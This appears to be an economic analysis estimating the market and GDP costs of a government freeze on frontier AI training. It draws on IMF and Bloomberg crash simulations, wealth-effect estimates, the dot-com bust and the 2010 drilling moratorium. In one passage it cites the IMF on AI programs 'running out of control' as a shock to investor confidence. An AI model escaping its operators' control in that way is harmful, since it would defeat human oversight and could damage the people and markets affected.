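The model counts $3 trillion of AI labs as part of the S&P 500, although neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is in the index. When the model came out, Anthropic had only just filed confidentially for its listing, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). The mistake is minor, since without the labs the index starts at $69 trillion and loses $18 trillion, or 26% instead of 27.8%. The labs might also have joined the index by 2028.

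The model's summary gives the "implied AI sector market cap loss" as $839.5 trillion. This can't be right, because companies can't lose more market value than they have, and the figure is more than 11 times the value of the whole index.

The figure is exactly 7.5 times $111.9 trillion, which the summary gives as the discounted value of all AI revenue lost through 2040. The model seems to have multiplied this revenue by a price-to-sales ratio. Investors sometimes value a company at 7.5 times its sales, but they use one year's sales because the ratio already accounts for later years. Applying the ratio to many years' sales counts the later years twice.

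A more sensible method is to convert the lost revenue into lost profit. If AI companies kept 20 cents of each dollar as profit, the $111.9 trillion of lost revenue would mean $22 trillion of lost profit. At 10 cents, it would mean $11 trillion. The $15.8 trillion that the AI groups lose in the sector table corresponds to about 14 cents. So the $20 trillion headline figure does not depend on the $839 trillion error and is roughly the size the model's revenue forecasts imply. Those forecasts remain the estimate's main weakness. Some of the lost profit would also have gone to companies that don't exist yet.

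### Objections from readers

One reader thought the model confused the stock market with the economy. The reader argued that investors who sell AI shares soon put the money into the next most promising companies, and that businesses do the same with real investment over a longer period. Trading on September 14 supports this for a mild scare, since more S&P 500 companies rose than fell that day. The model lets companies outside AI recover within a year, but assumes they first lose 12%, or $4.2 trillion. If investors moved their money and those companies lost nothing, the total fall would be about 22%.

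Another reader objected that the model ignores politics if there is no pause. Today's valuations make sense only if AI replaces human labor on an enormous scale, and the public would be unlikely to accept that quietly. If investors already expect a backlash, share prices already reflect part of the loss. The blogger expects a serious debate about regulation in 2027, and was selling 1% to 2% of the AI shares each week partly because that debate could hurt their price. Some of the 27.8% fall would therefore happen before the announcement, leaving a smaller fall on the day.

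A third reader doubted that two years would be enough to make AI safe. The blogger replied that governments would probably end the pause through a messy compromise, whether or not researchers had solved the problem. This also matters for share prices, because a pause that ends without a solution could easily lead to another.

### AI shares as insurance

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) argues that fear of AI may push up the price of AI shares. Someone who worries about losing a job to AI can buy the shares as partial insurance, because if AI does take the job, the shares will probably have risen sharply. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the outline and had AI agents produce nearly all of the paper, including the mathematics.

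In Chen's model, there is a small chance each year of a "singularity", a sudden leap in AI that raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share of it, leaving the household with 25% less. Dividends from AI shares more than triple, while those from other shares rise by a fifth. The household would value an extra dollar about three times as much after a singularity as before, so it will pay a lot today for shares that would do well in one.

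The table gives the price of $1 of yearly dividends if there is no risk of human extinction.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10.40 | $9.80 |
| 0.5% | $15.50 | $11.10 |
| 1% | $26.50 | $13.30 |

In the model, if the chance of a singularity is 1%, AI shares cost twice as much as other shares that pay the same dividend. The risk of extinction shrinks this premium, because insurance is worthless if nobody is alive to collect it. If a fifth of singularities killed everyone, AI shares would cost 1.7 times as much as the others.

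The premium exists because most households can't buy stakes in many of the AI companies that would best insure them. Founders and early investors own much of the industry privately, and some of the companies that would gain most don't exist yet. If households could invest in all of them, they could protect themselves fully and most of the premium would disappear. Households gained a little of this protection when Anthropic listed its shares in November.

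A freeze would reduce the premium by making a singularity less likely, and Chen's assumptions make it possible to estimate by how much. In a year when a singularity is impossible, the price of $1 of dividends equals 0.905 times the sum of that dollar and the following year's price. Suppose a pause rules out a singularity for two years, after which the chance returns to 1% a year:

0.905 × (1 + 0.905 × (1 + $26.50)) = $23.40

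AI shares lose 12% in a two-year freeze. A permanent freeze would cut their price to about $9.50, a loss of 64%. The length of the freeze matters a great deal in this model, unlike in the Bayesian Investor model, because the shares are still worth holding as insurance against a danger that will return in two years.

Unlike lost profits, a lost insurance premium doesn't necessarily make households worse off. A flood wall makes flood insurance less valuable, but it also makes residents safer. In Chen's model, the typical household consumes 25% less after a singularity, so it would gain from a freeze that prevented one, even though its AI shares would fall. Private owners of AI companies would lose. To the extent that the premium is real, the fall in share prices overstates the harm to everyone else.

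It is uncertain whether the hedging premium is real. In early November, technology shares cost slightly less relative to next year's expected profits than the market as a whole. That leaves little sign of a large premium, unless doubts about those profits were holding prices down. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) used data on 380 trillion tokens of AI use to find the companies whose shares tend to rise when AI use grows faster. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the most exposed fifth of companies earned 0.6 percentage points a week more than the least exposed fifth. This is also evidence against a hedging premium, because investors normally accept a lower return on shares they hold as insurance, so the most exposed companies should have earned less.

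But 0.6 points a week compounds to about 37% a year, which is too high to be an ordinary reward for risk and looks more like a run of good surprises about AI. In Chen's model, prices would rise and returns would be high for a while if investors were also coming to see a singularity as more likely. Borri and colleagues caution that their data cover an early and unusually fast phase of AI's spread.

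Chen's idea has some indirect support from the bond market. One explanation Andrews and Farboodi discuss for falling interest rates is that good news about AI makes shareholders richer while the people who buy safe bonds expect to consume less. Those bond buyers resemble the household in Chen's model, which fears AI progress and looks for protection.

Chen also uses the model to explain why people might want a freeze. In one example, a good singularity is more than twice as likely as a bad one, but a very cautious household would give up 1% of its consumption forever to block both. If the household were fully insured, it would let AI development continue. Chen admits that the general proof behind this result is wrong as written and holds only without extinction risk, so it is better to treat the example as an illustration. The prices in the table don't depend on that proof.

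Governments could also provide the insurance by promising to tax the winners and pay the losers if a singularity happened. In a more extreme example, the economy grows tenfold while the typical household's consumption falls by half. A 30% tax on AI owners would instead leave the household with three and a half times what it had before, even if the government wasted more than a quarter of the money. AI shares would then lose part of their premium without a freeze.

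## What simulations of an AI crash imply for a freeze

Estimating how a fall in share prices would affect output and jobs takes a model of the whole economy. The published simulations closest to a freeze describe an AI crash, in which investors lose faith in AI companies and spending on data centers drops. In the two most prominent, from the IMF and Bloomberg Economics, the US loses between 1.5% and 2% of its output. A freeze would cause some of the same damage, but it differs from a crash in several ways that affect the size of the loss.

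### What the simulations assume

The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), published in October, includes three possible futures for AI. In the best one, wide use of AI raises productivity, and the economy grows quickly with little inflation. In another, AI performs as hoped but chipmakers can't keep up with demand, so inflation and interest rates rise for a while. In the third, a crash, AI or its profits disappoint, investors pull out, US investment and Asian exports drop, share prices plunge and the dollar weakens, according to 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026).

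In the crash scenario, US output is 1.8% below the IMF's main forecast by 2028, and world output is 1.1% below it. In a $30 trillion economy, 1.8% is $540 billion a year. The main forecast is for US growth of 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027, according to The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth*. If the loss built up evenly over 2027 and 2028, it would reduce growth by about 0.9 percentage points a year, leaving roughly 1.4% in 2027. The IMF stresses that the scenario is not a forecast and doesn't say which of its three scenarios is most likely.

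Other reports of the scenario give different figures for the world. 凤凰网, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that it would lower world growth in 2028 by up to 1.3 percentage points, which refers to one year's growth rather than the level of output. Geo News' *Leaders weigh 'huge benefit', risks of AI for global economy* (2026) says that lower AI investment could reduce world GDP by 0.4% by 2028. This figure may cover only the investment cut, in which case falling share prices and tighter credit would account for almost two-thirds of the 1.1%. Or it may have been confused with one from an older, milder scenario. In January, the IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026) cited an estimate that a moderate fall in AI shares and tighter credit would lower world growth by 0.4 points.

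Bloomberg Economics' June 2026 scenario starts with a 20% fall in the S&P 500, about half the drop after the dot-com boom. Lenders take losses and charge risky borrowers more, companies become less certain, and data-center builders suspend their projects, which takes 3% off US investment. US growth in 2027 then falls from about 2% to 0.4%, with output shrinking for two quarters in a row, according to the Greek financial site sofokleous10.gr. The world loses about $1.6 trillion of output in the first year, and Taiwan and South Korea lose a larger share of their output than the United States does. The economists who ran the simulation describe the results as rough estimates for one scenario, according to 凤凰网's *AI泡沫若破裂代价多大？* (2026).

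The 3% fall in investment in Bloomberg's scenario probably understates what a strict freeze would stop. If total US investment is about a sixth of GDP, or $5 trillion, 3% of it is $150 billion. A research halt could cut the hyperscalers' yearly budget by roughly $340 billion, and a construction halt could cut it by $600 billion, although part of that budget goes to data centers abroad.

Dario Perkins of the research firm TS Lombard expects a harsher crash, probably in early 2028. He expects the S&P 500 to fall 30% and technology shares 40%, erasing about $20 trillion, according to 华尔街见闻's *AI崩盘终极推演* (2026). Smaller cloud companies and independent labs default, and lenders lose $125 billion to $190 billion. The drop in AI spending lowers US GDP by about 2% and eliminates about 800,000 jobs linked to data-center construction. Perkins still expects only a mild recession, because households and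 most companies are in good financial shape.

The 2% estimate is hard to explain by lost AI spending alone. Perkins puts that spending at about $1 trillion a year. If three-quarters of it buys imports, canceling all of it would reduce US output by only $250 billion, or 0.8%. The estimate must either leave out imports or include knock-on effects, such as laid-off builders spending less at restaurants.

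Vicky Redwood of Capital Economics, who is the least worried, expects AI investment to fall by around 10% in 2028 and the S&P 500 to end 2027 about 17% below its October 2026 peak (reported in Ma 2026, *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year*). In this forecast, the fall in investment reduces GDP by 0.1% and the fall in share prices reduces it by about 0.4%.

| Simulation | Fall in shares | Investment and credit | Effect on the United States |
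|---|---|---|---|
| IMF | Steep | Sharp fall in AI investment | Output 1.8% lower by 2028 |
| Bloomberg Economics | 20% | All investment down 3%, dearer credit | Growth of 0.4% in 2027 instead of about 2% |
| TS Lombard | 30% | AI spending plunges, lenders lose up to $190 billion | Output about 2% lower |
| Capital Economics | 17% | AI investment down 10% | Output about 0.5% lower |

### How much less households would spend

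Economists Jason Furman, Paul Krugman and Jared Bernstein discussed a possible AI bust on November 12 and agreed that it would hurt the United States mainly through the wealth effect, IBTimes UK reports. The wealth effect is also the easiest part of the simulations to check by hand. The calculation needs only the value of households' shares, the percentage by which they fall, and how much households cut spending for each dollar they lose.

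That last number is hard to measure because share prices and spending often rise together for the same reason. When the economy improves, companies earn more and workers get raises, so shoppers might have spent more even if nobody owned shares. *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek, 2021) addresses this problem by comparing areas within the United States. When the national market rises, residents gain more in areas where people own a lot of stock. If they spend some of the gain, local restaurants and hairdressers should hire more people, while factories that sell to the whole country should not.

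They found that pattern and estimated that households spend 3.2 cents more a year for each extra dollar of stock wealth. They also calculated that a 20% rise in share prices would increase the country's total wage bill by at least 1.7% unless the central bank acted to offset it. A 20% fall would presumably do the reverse.

In Bloomberg's scenario, American households would lose a fifth of their $67.8 trillion of stocks, or $13.6 trillion. If they spent 3.2 cents less a year for each dollar lost, their spending would fall by $434 billion a year, or 1.4% of GDP. The $150 billion cut in investment would subtract another 0.1% after removing imports. Using unrounded figures, the total is about 1.6%, close to the 1.5 points in Bloomberg's simulation.

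Some of that agreement is luck, because Bloomberg's model also includes more expensive credit and greater uncertainty, which increase the loss, and interest-rate cuts, which reduce it. Households take time to adjust, so part of the $434 billion would come after the first year. But the calculation shows that a fall of this size in share prices could cause most of the damage in the simulation without a banking crisis.

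If households cut spending by 3.2 cents for each dollar of stock wealth they lose, they would have to lose $16.9 trillion, a quarter of that wealth, for their spending to fall by the $540 billion in the IMF's scenario. Lower investment accounts for part of the loss in that scenario, so a smaller fall in share prices would be enough to produce it.

Other estimates of the wealth effect differ widely. Oxford Economics puts it at five cents on the dollar, up from less than two cents in 2010, according to Fortune's *It's getting harder to separate the stock market from the economy*. The article equates this with a 0.05% rise in consumer spending for every 1% rise in stock wealth. But 1% of households' stocks is $678 billion, and 0.05% of roughly $20 trillion in consumer spending is $10 billion, or 1.5 cents per dollar of stock wealth. Five cents is more likely the intended figure, because the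 article also gives the 2010 figure in cents.

Redwood's forecast implies a much weaker effect than 3.2 cents on the dollar. A 17% fall would cost households $11.5 trillion, and if that lowers GDP by 0.4%, or $120 billion, each dollar lost reduces GDP by about one cent. Furman's simulation with the Federal Reserve's model also showed a small effect, partly because interest rates can respond in it. The 3.2-cent estimate measures how households respond before the central bank reacts.

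*Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption*, by the Atlanta Fed economists Mitra and Rapach (2026), found evidence that consumer spending now responds more strongly to changes in stock wealth than it used to. The paper projects that if the S&P 500 fell by 25%, 35% or 50%, consumer spending would fall by a large amount by historical standards. The S&P 500 has fallen by more than 25% five times since the mid-twentieth century.

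The table gives the yearly loss in household spending, before any rescue, as a share of GDP. It assumes that households' stocks fall by the same percentage as the S&P 500.

| Fall in share prices | Household loss | At 1 cent | At 3.2 cents | At 5 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17% (Capital Economics) | $11.5 trillion | 0.4% | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| 20% (Bloomberg Economics) | $13.6 trillion | 0.5% | 1.4% | 2.3% |
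| 27.8% (Bayesian Investor's pause) | $18.8 trillion | 0.6% | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| 35% (Mitra and Rapach) | $23.7 trillion | 0.8% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| 50% (Mitra and Rapach) | $33.9 trillion | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.7% |

GDP would fall by somewhat less than the table shows, since some of what households stopped buying would have been imported. The table's estimates would also hold only if share prices stayed low. Few people cut their spending because of one bad week in the market, and chip shares in 2026 repeatedly recovered much of their losses within weeks. People who hadn't yet started to spend their latest gains would also have less to cut.

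### Whether the result would be a recession

Furman pointed out in the November discussion that stock-market busts alone have rarely caused recessions. But an older article, BNN Bloomberg's *Cratering Markets Blowing a Bigger Hole in Consumer Psychology*, notes that the S&P 500 had almost never fallen 20% without a recession in the previous hundred years. Both can be true, because markets can fall when investors see a recession coming. The article appeared during the 2022 decline, and although the index lost about a quarter of its value that year, no recession followed.

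Redwood similarly argues that although recessions have sometimes followed investment booms, as in 2001, a drop in capital spending alone has generally not been enough to cause one.

Both arguments consider one shock alone, but a strict freeze would lower share prices and investment at the same time, and it could also cut off credit. The IMF warns that disappointing AI profits would hit shares and debt together, and that AI now makes up a large part of both markets, according to The Irish Times' *International Monetary Fund warns of AI-driven market correction in global economy* (2026). Bernstein worries that hidden borrowing and circular deals could make a bust worse. In Bloomberg's simulation of the combined shocks, US output shrinks for two quarters, a common rule of thumb for a recession, though growth for the whole year stays just above zero.

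None of these simulations produces a financial crisis like 2008's. Bloomberg's economists think defaults would strain the financial system without bringing it down, much as in 2000. Lenders' losses can do more harm per dollar than shareholders' losses, but even Perkins' upper estimate of credit losses, $190 billion, is less than 1% of what shareholders lose in the same scenario.

Furman was more frightened by what a recession might do to jobs. Companies that lay people off in a downturn usually hire again when sales recover. He feared that this time they would permanently replace those workers with AI. Under a freeze, companies could still do this with today's models, but they would not get better ones that could replace more workers.

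### How a freeze differs from a crash

In a crash, investors decide that AI will earn much less than they had hoped. In a freeze, today's models would keep earning money. Redwood calculates that AI companies' revenue from outside customers would have to grow tenfold by 2030 to justify planned spending. A freeze would make that growth less likely, but it would also remove some of the spending that the revenue has to justify. The hyperscalers could therefore do better in a freeze than in a crash, while chipmakers would lose orders in both.

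A government can also plan a freeze, unlike a crash. Officials could warn lenders, phase in the rules and set a date for training to resume. A developer who expects to need a site again in two years has a reason to keep it, and a bank has a reason to extend the loan. But a promised end date would help only if investors believed that normal progress would follow.

The crash simulations don't really model doubt about future rules. Bloomberg includes a rise in uncertainty about profits, but that fades as companies report their sales. Under a freeze, companies would have to guess how inspectors would treat an experiment near the limit, whether the next Congress would extend the ban, and whether other countries were cheating. They might put off investment that the law still allowed. For example, a cloud company could legally build a data center for inference during a research halt, but it might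 wait if it thought a construction halt could come next.

The largest gap in the simulations is productivity. Bloomberg's assumptions cover share prices, credit, confidence and investment, which all affect how much people spend, but they don't include a loss in what the economy can produce. If AI raises productivity less than people had hoped, as it may in the IMF's crash, the country hasn't given up any gains it could have had, but a freeze might block real ones.

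Redwood expects AI to add about 1% a year to US productivity for several years, even after investment falls. Suppose half of that gain depends on better models, in line with the central assumption in Bayesian Investor's model. A freeze would then lower growth by half a percentage point a year. After two years, output would be 1% lower than otherwise, which is less than the 1.8% loss in the IMF's crash. The loss would pass 1.8% in the fourth year and reach about 5% after ten. Most of the cost of a short freeze would therefore come from lower spending, which can recover, while most of the cost of a long one would come from the missing productivity.

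The half point is very uncertain. The IMF's January update put AI's potential contribution to world growth at 0.1 to 0.8 points a year, depending on how fast companies and governments adopt it. If slow adoption is holding productivity back, as that range suggests, a freeze of a few years might cost little.

The cost of a freeze also depends on what would have happened without one. The IMF's main forecast already assumes that the boom in AI demand will moderate, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). Redwood and Perkins both expect AI investment to drop in 2028 even without a freeze. If share prices were going to fall 17% and a freeze made that 28%, only the extra 11 points would be due to the freeze. At 3.2 cents of lost spending per dollar of lost share value, the freeze would then reduce spending by 0.8% of GDP instead of 2%.

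Something similar applies if a freeze follows an AI accident or attack. The IMF notes that AI programs running out of control, or a devastating AI-enabled cyberattack, could shake investors' confidence on their own. Governments would be most likely to order a freeze after such an event, when shares had already fallen. A freeze might reassure some investors. Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's head, said in October that without safeguards "the risks may exceed the opportunities", Geo News reports.

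### Applying the numbers to the three designs

The wealth effect and the investment cuts together give a rough first estimate of the loss from each kind of freeze. The estimates assume that share prices fall 5% under a training cap, 25% under a research halt and 30% under a construction halt. The 5% lies in the middle of the range consistent with the September 14 sell-off, the 25% comes from Bayesian Investor's model with training dependence at about a third, and the 30% is the fall in Perkins' crash. The table's investment column assumes that three-quarters of the canceled spending would have bought imports. All losses are percentages of a year's GDP.

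| | Training cap | Research halt | Construction halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed fall in share prices | 5% | 25% | 30% |
| Lost household spending, at 3.2 cents | 0.4% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Lost investment in the United States | Under 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Total | 0.4% | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| Total at 1 cent to 5 cents | 0.1% to 0.6% | 0.8% to 3.1% | 1.2% to 3.9% |

By this estimate, a research halt would cost slightly more than the IMF's crash, and a training cap would be hard to notice in the national accounts. Lower household spending accounts for more than four-fifths of the loss in every column, so an error in the assumed fall in share prices would matter much more than an error in the investment figures. If shares fell only 10% after a research halt, the total loss would be 1% instead of 2.1%.

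The totals leave out bad loans, companies' hesitation and lost productivity, all of which would add to the cost. They also leave out any rescue. Some of the cost would come after the first year, because existing contracts would keep some data-center spending going and households would adjust gradually.

### How far interest-rate cuts could help

When households and companies spend too little, a central bank can cut interest rates, which makes borrowing cheaper and supports share and house prices. In Bloomberg's simulation, the Federal Reserve cuts rates three or four times, a total of 0.75 to 1 percentage point if each cut is the usual quarter point. The 0.4% growth in 2027 already includes the effect of these cuts.

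Perkins also thinks the Fed has plenty of room to cut interest rates. They are well above zero, unlike in the years after 2008, when the Fed had almost nothing left to cut. An analyst quoted in Fortune (2025) told clients that central bankers and lawmakers have more reason to support the market than they used to, because the spending of richer households now depends so much on share prices.

The obstacle to cutting interest rates is inflation. The IMF expects world consumer prices to rise 4.7% in 2026 and 4.1% in 2027, largely because of the war in the Middle East and the high price of oil. In January, before the war made inflation worse, the IMF advised central banks in countries with above-target inflation to be cautious about cutting rates.

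A freeze would ease some of the pressure on prices. Demand for AI hardware is "contributing to inflationary pressures", according to the IMF report quoted in Business Standard's *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists*. Less building would mean less competition for electricians, turbines and memory chips. According to the January update, the boom is also likely to push up the neutral interest rate, especially in the United States. This is the rate that neither speeds up the economy nor slows it down. If a freeze ended the boom, the neutral rate would probably fall, and a Fed rate that had been right before the freeze would be too high. The Fed would then have good reason to cut even with inflation somewhat above target.

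Rate cuts could replace some of the lost spending in the first year or two of a freeze, but they couldn't make up for the models that went untrained. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, expects AI to let the economy produce more without necessarily raising inflation, 凤凰网 reports. If he is right, stopping AI's progress would leave the economy with less capacity than the Fed had counted on, and low interest rates would then push up prices instead of output.

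Rate cuts might also do less than usual for long-term borrowers. The Fed sets short-term rates, while the rates on mortgages and data-center loans depend more on the bond market. Bond yields have risen sharply in 2026 because investors worry about inflation and government debt, and the IMF calls the market "fragile". Investors normally buy government bonds when shares crash, which pushes long-term rates down. But if hedge funds had to sell bonds to meet margin calls, or if investors took the cuts as a sign that the Fed had given up on controlling inflation, long-term rates could stay high.

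### Whether Congress and the White House would step in

The government could also replace lost spending with tax cuts or checks. To make up the $540 billion in the IMF's scenario, it would have to send about $1,600 to every American, and they would have to spend all of it. Since people save some of what they receive, the cost would be higher.

The Democrats had just won the midterm elections, and Krugman predicted that a bust within the next two years would bring no such response because the White House and Congress would be unable to agree. Furman declined to guess what Trump would do, but he recalled Trump's aggressive response to COVID and suggested that the president might want to sign stimulus checks again. Bernstein noted that the budget deficit was already above 6% of GDP. Adding $540 billion would raise it to around 8%, while the IMF is urging governments to borrow less.

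Some support for the economy would come without a vote, because in a downturn people pay less tax and more of them claim unemployment benefits. The IMF recommends relying on these automatic stabilizers first, and limiting any extra aid to the companies and households that need it most, with a fixed end date.

Krugman's doubt may apply less to a freeze than to a crash. If Congress ordered the freeze, it would already have agreed with the president on a major economic measure, or overridden a veto, and it could include the aid in the same bill. Workers laid off from canceled construction projects would be easy to identify. A president who imposed a freeze by executive order, without that agreement, would still need Congress to approve new money.

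## What earlier investment busts and ordered halts cost

The simulations rely on guesses about how investors, lenders and companies would react to a shock, but two past episodes show how they reacted to real ones. In the telecommunications and dot-com bust of 2000 to 2002, a technology boom collapsed without any government order. In 2010, the US government halted new deepwater oil wells for several months but let existing wells keep producing, much as a freeze would halt training but not inference.

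### The telecom and dot-com bust

The telecom boom grew out of new technology and a 1996 law that opened phone markets to competition. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003) point out in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* that demand became very hard to forecast. According to Doms, in *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment*, the head of Level 3, which built long-distance fiber-optic networks, said internet traffic would double every three to four months, which means growing at least eightfold a year. It was probably doubling about once a year. Companies more than doubled the length of US fiber routes between 1996 and 2000, and 20 long-distance networks ended up serving Chicago alone.

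Between March 2000 and October 2002, the S&P 500 fell 49% and the Nasdaq Composite 78%. Telecom shares such as Nortel and Cisco, rather than the better-remembered dot-com companies, made up most of the stock-market wealth lost in the first two years, according to The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002).

Capital spending by telecom service companies dropped from $121 billion in 2000 to $49 billion in 2002. That 60% cut lies between the cuts estimated for a research halt (42%) and a construction halt (75%), although it took two years. The telecom cut equaled about 0.7% of GDP, compared with 1.1% for the research halt.

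Investment in computers, software and communications equipment added about 0.75 percentage points a year to economic growth from 1998 to 2000, then subtracted 0.4 points in 2001. Doms estimates that telecom companies caused over two-thirds of the 2001 drop in technology spending. Dot-coms accounted for only 7.5% or 13% of the drop from 2000 to 2002, according to two rough estimates.

### Why the recession was mild

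The 2001 recession lasted eight months, from March to November, and was one of the mildest since the Second World War. But unemployment kept rising until mid-2003.

One reason output held up is that technology spending fell only to its 1999 level. Because prices had dropped, the same money bought 30% more equipment in 2002 than in 1999. Productivity also grew by more than 4% a year from the end of 2000 through 2003, partly because companies were still learning to use what they had bought. This lends some support to the view that companies could keep finding uses for today's AI models during a freeze.

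The Federal Reserve also cut interest rates from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001, about five times as much as in Bloomberg's simulation of an AI crash. Inflation is now above target, so the Fed might not be able to cut rates that much again. The mild recession of 2001 is therefore weak evidence that a similar fall in share prices would do little harm now.

Lenders fared much worse than the economy as a whole. Telecom companies owed about $650 billion early in the bust, according to InternetNews' *Railroad Shakeout A Precedent For Telecom Companies?*. In 2002, companies defaulted on a record $98 billion of US high-yield bonds, and telecom companies accounted for more than half of the defaults by value in the first nine months. Investors in defaulted telecom bonds recovered an average of 16 cents on the dollar. In the invented example of a failed data center, lenders recovered 63 cents. That may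 be too optimistic, although those lenders could seize the building and many bondholders have no such claim. Despite these losses, the high-yield market stayed orderly and had recovered strongly by the end of 2002.

The $650 billion equaled about 6% of US GDP. The hyperscalers' debt of roughly $1.3 trillion is about 4% of GDP today, but adding their off-balance-sheet commitments brings the total to more than 13%. Neither figure includes what smaller cloud companies and data-center developers owe.

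### What happened to the idle fiber

The usual consolation for this bust is that the fiber became useful later. Companies had good reason to lay more than they needed, because digging a trench costs far more than the glass inside it. Adding spare strands while the trench was open was cheaper than digging again.

Estimates differed on how much of the fiber was idle. Lightwave's *Up and down with the analysts* (2001) traces the best-known figure to the bank Merrill Lynch, which estimated that only 3% of available US capacity carried traffic. Others counted unused strands or empty slots in network equipment, and people often confused these measures, according to Lightwave's *Is too much fiber not enough?*. Fiber makers argued that there was no glut of fiber already connected to equipment.

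Prices are better evidence. The cost of leasing long-distance telecom capacity fell by an average of 70% over two years, according to TeleGeography research cited by Light Reading. A research halt would lower chip rents by an estimated 25% if customers' total spending stayed the same. The telecom figure shows how much further rents can fall when new capacity keeps arriving and owners are desperate for cash.

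Better technology made the fiber glut worse. The best equipment could send 20 gigabits a second through one strand of fiber in 1996 and 400 by 2000, a 20-fold increase. If traffic doubled every year, it grew 16-fold over that period, so better equipment could in principle have carried all of the growth on existing fiber. AI companies face a similar risk, because more efficient software lets the same chips serve more customers. A freeze that still allowed research on efficiency could therefore prolong a chip glut.

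Network Computing's *VoIP Lights Up "Dark Fiber"* (2006) reports that by April 2006, long-distance companies had begun using capacity that had been dormant for years, with internet phone calls an early source of demand. But much of the fiber from the 1990s never carried any data, according to Communications of the ACM, and companies have since laid new lines. Internet users got cheap capacity out of the bust, but most of the people who had paid for it did not get their money back.

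### The 2010 drilling moratorium

On April 20, 2010, BP's Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven people and starting an oil spill. On May 28, the government suspended most new drilling in water deeper than 500 feet for six months. A court blocked the order in June, and the government issued a revised one on July 12, still due to end on November 30.

The order stopped work on 33 rigs, according to *Moratorium, Jobs, and Oil Revenue*, a text from the national commission on the spill. The order did not apply to the 591 deepwater wells already producing oil or to more than 4,500 shallow-water wells.

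In September, *Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010), a joint study by several federal agencies, officially estimated a temporary loss of up to 8,000 to 12,000 jobs in the five Gulf states. Most earlier forecasts were higher, including one from the federal drilling regulator.

Joseph Mason, a banking professor at Louisiana State University, made two of the other forecasts. He wrote the first, *The Economic Cost of a Moratorium* (Mason, 2010), in July for an industry-funded group that opposed the halt. American Energy Alliance's *The Economic Cost of a Moratorium on Offshore Oil and Gas Exploration* (2010) summarizes the result as a loss of just over 8,000 Gulf jobs. Mason's September forecast, reported in API's *New Study* (2010), was more than twice as high.

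| Forecaster | Gulf jobs lost |
|---|---|
| Louisiana oil and gas association | 30,000 to 46,000 |
| Dismukes, an LSU economist | 35,000 |
| Federal drilling regulator | 23,000 |
| Mason, September | 19,536 |
| Federal agencies, September | 8,000 to 12,000 |
| Mason, July | Over 8,000 |

### One disputed step in the forecasts

Before the halt, 46 rigs were working in deep water, and the federal economists estimated that an average of 31 would be idle during it. Oil companies would still pay to lease the idle rigs, and the lease is about half the cost of running a rig, but they would buy hardly any supplies or services. After adding back wages that workers would still receive, the economists estimated that spending would fall by $1.8 billion over six months.

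The economists then assumed that a lasting drop in spending eliminates one job for every $92,136. Dividing $1.8 billion by that amount gives 19,536 jobs. They counted only 40% to 60% of those jobs as lost, because companies lay off fewer people when they expect work to resume, and because BP was spending heavily on the cleanup.

Mason's September forecast is also exactly 19,536, so it appears to be the government's calculation without the final discount. Mason and the government seem to have agreed about the spending but disagreed about how employers would respond to a temporary halt. The agencies admitted they did not know the right discount with any precision.

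Early evidence supported a lower estimate of job losses. By September 10, 41 of the 46 rigs were still in the Gulf, although local politicians had predicted an exodus. Most companies had kept their crews because skilled workers are expensive to replace, and had put some of them to work on maintenance and upgrades. The agencies estimated that about 2,000 of 9,700 rig workers would lose their jobs or leave the region, while most earlier forecasts had assumed that nearly all would be laid off.

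### What happened to jobs

Employment in the five Louisiana parishes (counties) most dependent on offshore drilling rose 0.7% between April and July, about the same as nationally. Unemployment there rose 0.9 percentage points, less than the 1.4 points for Louisiana as a whole. By mid-September, 820 people in Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas were claiming unemployment benefits because of the moratorium, out of more than 300,000 claimants. Self-employed people generally couldn't claim, so this count misses some of the small contractors who were hurt most.

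A later study, Aldy's *The Labor Market Impacts of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Oil Drilling Moratorium* (2014), also found no large loss. It estimated that the spill, the cleanup and the drilling halt together led to a net increase in jobs and wages in Louisiana's oil-dependent parishes.

Neither result shows that the moratorium was harmless, because spending on the cleanup masked its effect. BP spent over $8 billion on the spill in the first three months of the moratorium, while drilling companies cut their spending by about $1 billion. A training freeze would bring no comparable spending unless Congress provided it. But some drilling would have stopped after the explosion even without an order, so the moratorium caused only part of any loss.

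Mason (2015) told Congress five years later that economic activity in the Gulf was "still moribund". By then the price of oil had more than halved in a little over a year, which would have depressed drilling anyway.

The halt reduced work before it reduced oil production. The federal economists expected it to lower output by 82,000 barrels a day in 2011, about 1.5% of US production, with the effect peaking in 2013. Companies could still pump that oil later. Much of the cost of a short training freeze would also appear after the freeze ended.

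### Comparing the assets

| | Telecom bust | Drilling moratorium | Training freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life of the main asset | Decades for fiber | Decades for rigs | Years for chips, decades for buildings |
| Ability to pay | $650 billion of debt, many defaults | Large companies could wait, small suppliers struggled | Hyperscalers strong, some labs and smaller cloud companies weak |
| End date | None | Six months | Depends on the law |
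| Other uses | Few until traffic grew | Maintenance, or drilling elsewhere | Inference |

Chips have one clear advantage over fiber because they can switch from training to inference within hours, but they lose value faster while idle. In the late 1990s, computer prices fell 21% a year after adjusting for quality, while communications equipment prices fell 3.4% a year by official figures. Doms thinks the second number is too low, but buried fiber loses value even more slowly than the equipment attached to it. The table shows how much of its value an idle asset keeps at each rate, not counting wear.

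| Time idle | Falling 21% a year | Falling 3.4% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 62% | 93% |
| 5 years | 31% | 84% |
| 10 years | 9% | 71% |

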